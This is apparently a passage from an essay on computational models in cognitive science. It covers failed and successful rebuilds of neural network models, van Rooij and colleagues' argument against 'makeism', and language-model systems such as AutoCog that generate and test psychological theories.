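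Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, rebuilt the model twice, and only one version reproduced the original results. They traced the difference to the training items, in particular to how many features the animals and artefacts had and how often those features occurred together. When they trained the network on the items from an earlier study of the same model and then cut connections, it had more trouble with artefacts than with animals.

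Defenders of the model could reasonably say that the list belongs to the theory, because it represents what animals and artefacts are like. But the explanation then needs evidence about the features of real animals and artefacts, and it depends less on the type of damage than the modellers thought. Guest and colleagues also tested a model of routine sequences of actions, in which four of the five types of damage they tried had equivalent effects. The choice among those four was an incidental detail in that model, but they could establish this only by trying each type.

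### When the time step makes the discovery

In 2006 Eugene Izhikevich published a simulation of 1,000 neurons whose connections carry signals with different delays and change with experience. He reported that it developed 5,000 to 6,000 "polychronous groups", sets of neurons that fire one after another in a reliable pattern. Because there were several times as many groups as neurons, he suggested that such a network could have an enormous memory. He also published his code, which was unusual then.

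In *Reproducing Polychronization* (2018), Pauli, Weidel and colleagues got Izhikevich's code running after small repairs and found 4,305 groups. They then rebuilt the model in NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons. Although they were very experienced and could read the original code, their first version produced only five groups in ten runs.

Some of the differences arose when two connected neurons fired in the same millisecond. The program must then either strengthen or weaken the connection first, and the two versions did this in different orders. The order of the arithmetic also mattered, because computers round most fractions. On a typical machine, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. After Pauli and colleagues had fixed the larger differences, the two versions could produce identical firing for hours of simulated time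 before errors of this size made them diverge.

Once the versions matched exactly, Pauli and colleagues ran their version with 100 different seeds. In 87 runs the network had a rhythm of about 60 cycles a second, and in the other 13 it had one of about 40, which Izhikevich had not reported. They then made a version that followed the same ideas but generated its own random numbers. In that version, 14 runs had the faster rhythm and 86 had the slower one, and they did not find out why.

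The time step had the largest consequences. Izhikevich had used steps of one millisecond, about ten times longer than usual, and the simulated voltages sometimes reached an impossible 1,000 millivolts. Pauli and colleagues separated two effects of the long time step, using their own corrected program to count the groups.

| How the program handles time | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Voltages and impulses both in 1-millisecond steps, as in the original | About 4,300 |
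| Voltages in 0.1-millisecond steps, impulses still only once a millisecond | About 13,000 |
| Voltages and impulses both in 0.1-millisecond steps | About 151 |

With the finest time steps, the network had fewer groups than neurons. Forcing all impulses onto the same one-millisecond grid had made neurons fire together more often than the equations implied. The number of groups also depended on an unexplained rule that a group must contain a chain at least seven neurons long. In the original model, lowering this minimum to five raised the number of groups from 4,305 to 27,116, and raising it to ten cut the number to 608.

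Other details turned out not to matter. The original program strengthened every changeable connection slightly once a second, supposedly to revive silent neurons, and removing this step hardly changed the number of groups. So a reader could not have worked out from the theory alone or the code alone which lines the result depended on.

### Rebuilding models from published descriptions

Izhikevich's readers had his code, but readers of modelling papers more often have only the article. *Towards Reproducible Descriptions of Neuronal Network Models* (Nordlie, Gewaltig and Plesser, 2009) compared 14 articles about network models and found little agreement on how to describe one. The articles differed in the order of the material, the style of the diagrams and even the notation for the same kind of equation. Some left out details of how the neurons behave and referred readers to other publications.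 Ten described the model in the methods section, as if it were a tool rather than a result.

Nordlie and colleagues define a network model as "an explicit and specific hypothesis" about the structure of part of the nervous system and the behaviour of its components. They argue that code is not an ideal way to state such a hypothesis, even though it leaves nothing unspecified. The overall structure of a network is very hard to work out from a long script, and the script usually relies on a simulator whose hidden workings may change. Rerunning the same program is not an independent test, because it should give the same result even if it does something quite different from what the article claims.

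A later team rebuilt one of the 14 models, a small cortical circuit by Stefan Häusler and Wolfgang Maass. According to *Characteristic columnar connectivity caters to cortical computation*, the team confirmed the findings but could hardly have done so from the original article alone. The article omitted several values, and others differed from those in the code. For example, the program drew the delays between neurons at random, which the team could learn only from the code.

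In *Replicability or reproducibility?*, Miłkowski, Hensel and Hohol (2018) distinguish replicating a model, which means running the original code on the original data, from reproducing it, which means writing new code from the published description. Replication can catch a misprint in an article. Reproduction can also reveal hidden assumptions and bugs, and Miłkowski and colleagues consider it much more important for long-term progress. Goodwin's feedback loop supports their view, because rerunning his machine would presumably have produced the same false oscillations, whereas Lloyd's new program did not oscillate.

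Their main example is an attempt by Tiina Manninen and colleagues to rebuild four models of calcium activity in astrocytes, star-shaped cells that influence signalling between neurons. The articles on three of the models gave too little information, and two had serious mistakes in their equations. The team could reproduce only one model from its article and a later correction. When they gave this model the numerical values from another model of the same phenomenon, it behaved completely differently.

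Original code often isn't available, and it doesn't always help when it is. In a survey of 242 articles in three computational neuroscience journals, Miłkowski and colleagues found code for 32%. In *A long journey into reproducible computational neuroscience*, Topalidou, Leblois and colleagues (2015) describe obtaining 6,000 lines of code for a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help to select actions. They couldn't compile it because some of the software it needed had disappeared. The article describing the model contained errors and gaps, so they had to bring in two of the original authors, and rebuilding the model took about three months. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* describes another case, in which researchers ran a model with slightly newer software than its authors had used and got the published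 result for one value of a time constant but not for another.

Some rebuilds go well. The 2023 editorial *Reproducibility in neuroscience* describes a team that rebuilt a "neural clock", a network that learns sequences, and recovered the original's main findings. Another team, working only from an article, rebuilt a model of a neuron in the hippocampus and recovered its core features, but could not explain some discrepancies. These examples don't show how common failure is, since researchers may be more likely to write about rebuilds that gave them trouble.

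### How much detail to publish

Topalidou and colleagues quote a well-known remark that an article about a computational result is only "advertising", and that the real scholarship is the software, code and data. Miłkowski and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of publishing everything. They want code to go into public repositories, but they think an article should contain all the information relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else, because irrelevant detail makes an explanation harder to understand. They cite *The Journal of Neuroscience*, which stopped accepting supplementary material in 2010, after reviewers had asked for more and more code and authors had supplied too much for anyone to check properly.

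They also think a reader should be able to rebuild a model without knowing what computer or software its authors used. A result that depends on such things counts against the model. By this standard, if a reader can get thousands of groups only by using Izhikevich's one-millisecond step, that is a fault in the result rather than a gap in the article.

But modellers often don't know which details are relevant. Izhikevich had no reason to discuss the time step at length if he thought it made no difference, and he could have tested that only by changing it. A modeller who wants to follow the rule therefore has to rerun the model with other time steps, seeds and thresholds, as Pauli and colleagues did, before deciding what to leave out. The code is still needed as a record of what ran.

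If a model works only when people run its author's code, they may not know what the theory is. Ten laboratories could run the code and get the same number of groups without learning whether the number came from the delays between neurons or from the simulation's time step. To state a theory, somebody has to identify the parts of the program that are supposed to correspond to the brain and describe them in words or equations. Critics can then check the program against that description. Guest and Martin put a written specification between the theory and the code for similar reasons.

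### The case against "makeism"

Guest has also argued, with Iris van Rooij and others, against a much stronger view of what building can achieve, which *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* calls makeism. Makeists believe that people can build cognition in a computer and that building it is sufficient to explain it. Some also believe that building it is necessary.

Against the idea that people can build cognition, van Rooij and colleagues offer a theorem. An engineer receives examples of situations and of what people do in them, and has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

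Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as the length n of the situation's description grows. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might do any of 10 in a given situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

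The proof uses another problem, already known to be NP-hard. You get examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a promise that either some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and you have to say which is true. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve this problem too, because you could run it on some of the examples and test whether the resulting program beat guessing on the others. So if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, the engineer's task has none either.

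Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the near future will be a "decoy", which may look human but will differ enormously from people when tested properly. The theorem does not support a conclusion this strong. In the proof, the examples can come from any source, including sources with no resemblance to human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that no fast method works for every source, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard ones. Similarly, the foraging problem is NP-hard in general but easy when every site has plenty of food. The theorem also does not limit what an engineer can do with a source that has helpful regularities, as human language does.

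The objection to treating building as sufficient holds without the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues use the example of sorting a list, which many procedures can do. Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and moves it into place among those already sorted. Both produce the same ordered list, so somebody who builds a machine that sorts as people do has not yet discovered how people sort. More observations can narrow the possibilities. If a list of ten items is already in order, insertion sort needs 9 comparisons, while the simplest version of bubble sort still makes 45. A psychologist could look for this difference in how long people take, but many other procedures would remain possible.

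As for necessity, the theorem is an example of using ideas from computer science to study cognition without building anything. This is compatible with Guest and Martin's insistence on implementing theories, because coding a theory of one ability to see what follows from it is very different from trying to recreate the ability.

Van Rooij and colleagues do want scientists to run simulations, as computerised thought experiments. A simulation can show whether a proposed mechanism could produce a phenomenon, and it lets scientists explore "what if" questions too complicated to think through unaided. One good example they cite is the study of damaged networks by Guest, Caso and Cooper, who asked what would happen if the same network had learned from a different list. The answer undermined an explanation, though it didn't directly show what happens in a patient's brain. Van Rooij and colleagues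 also endorse a point that Wendy Lehnert made in the 1970s about programs that answer questions in ordinary language, that the most interesting failures reveal a problem missing from the theory.

Scientists who build task-performing models can reply that few of them are makeists in this sense. Cao and Yamins, for example, require a model to do the task and also match the brain's activity, so they don't treat building as sufficient. These scientists can also argue that a thought experiment about object recognition has to recognise objects, which an oracle model can't do. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that recognising objects from eight categories is far from human perception, which has no fixed list of categories. That is true, but it limits what the model explains and doesn't make the model a decoy.

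### Programs that write models

Van Rooij and colleagues also wrote that there is no way to automate the explanation of minds. Others have since tried to automate at least part of it. In 2025 Pablo Castro and colleagues used a language model to write short programs that predict choices in a reward-learning task, and to keep improving the most successful ones. For each of three species, the programs outperformed the best models scientists had written. Milena Rmus and colleagues built a similar system, GeCCo, the same year.

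*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that automates the experiments as well. It starts with two rival theories, each written as a program. Language models design an experiment for which the two theories predict different results, recruit participants online, compare the results with each program's output, and rewrite the less successful theory. The cycle then repeats.

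The participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability, much as in the experiment where psychologists had used Centaur to improve a theory. People might follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, count the favourable ratings, or add up the ratings weighted by each expert's reliability. After five cycles and 250 participants, one of AutoCog's two surviving theories covered all three strategies with a single formula. It weights each rating by the expert's reliability raised to a power, which differs from participant to participant. Suppose an expert with a reliability of 0.9 recommends product A, and two experts, each with a reliability of 0.6, recommend product B.

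| Power | Total for A | Total for B | Choice | What the person seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | B | Count the recommendations |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | B | Add up the reliabilities |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.16 | A | Follow the best expert |

The other surviving theory is that people have two strategies, following the best expert and adding up weighted ratings, and switch between them from one choice to the next. Both theories predicted behaviour better than the theories AutoCog started with, but they describe different mechanisms. If a person chooses A in 30% of cases like this one, either theory could be right. An experimenter could tell them apart by varying how close the two totals are. In its simplest form, the switching theory predicts 30% whenever the two strategies disagree, while a person who uses a single formula should choose less consistently when the totals are close.

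Jagadish and colleagues also tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. When the choices contained no noise, the better of the two final theories typically came within about five percentage points of the true strategy's choice rates, while the starting theories were off by about 26. But a language model rated the similarity of the final theories' mechanisms to the true one at only about 0.70 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average includes the worse theory in each pair, and a language model may not be a reliable judge of mechanisms. Still, the result suggests that a program can predict choices accurately before it correctly describes the process that produces them.

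AutoCog runs every theory before testing it against data and sends it back to the language model if it fails, so running is a minimum requirement. It still shows that the instructions are complete and produce choices, which is more than many verbal theories do. Writing a working program was an achievement when it took months, but a language model can now produce hundreds, and some will fit the data by luck. A program that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 two-way choices right, so about ten out of 500 such programs will do so. On 20 new choices, those ten will be right only about half the time.

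AutoCog's most persuasive result came from a new experiment of this sort. In a version of the task where experts gave numerical scores, it produced the theory that people become less sensitive to increases in a score as it rises, so going from 1 to 2 matters more than going from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered the theory's distinctive predictions and confirmed them with new participants.

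This is some evidence against the claim that nobody can automate the explanation of minds, though people chose the task, the range of possible experiments and the theories AutoCog started with. AutoCog also states its theories in English. The English version of the single-formula theory explains why one person counts recommendations and another follows the best expert, but it mentions only one of the program's three adjustable numbers, the power.
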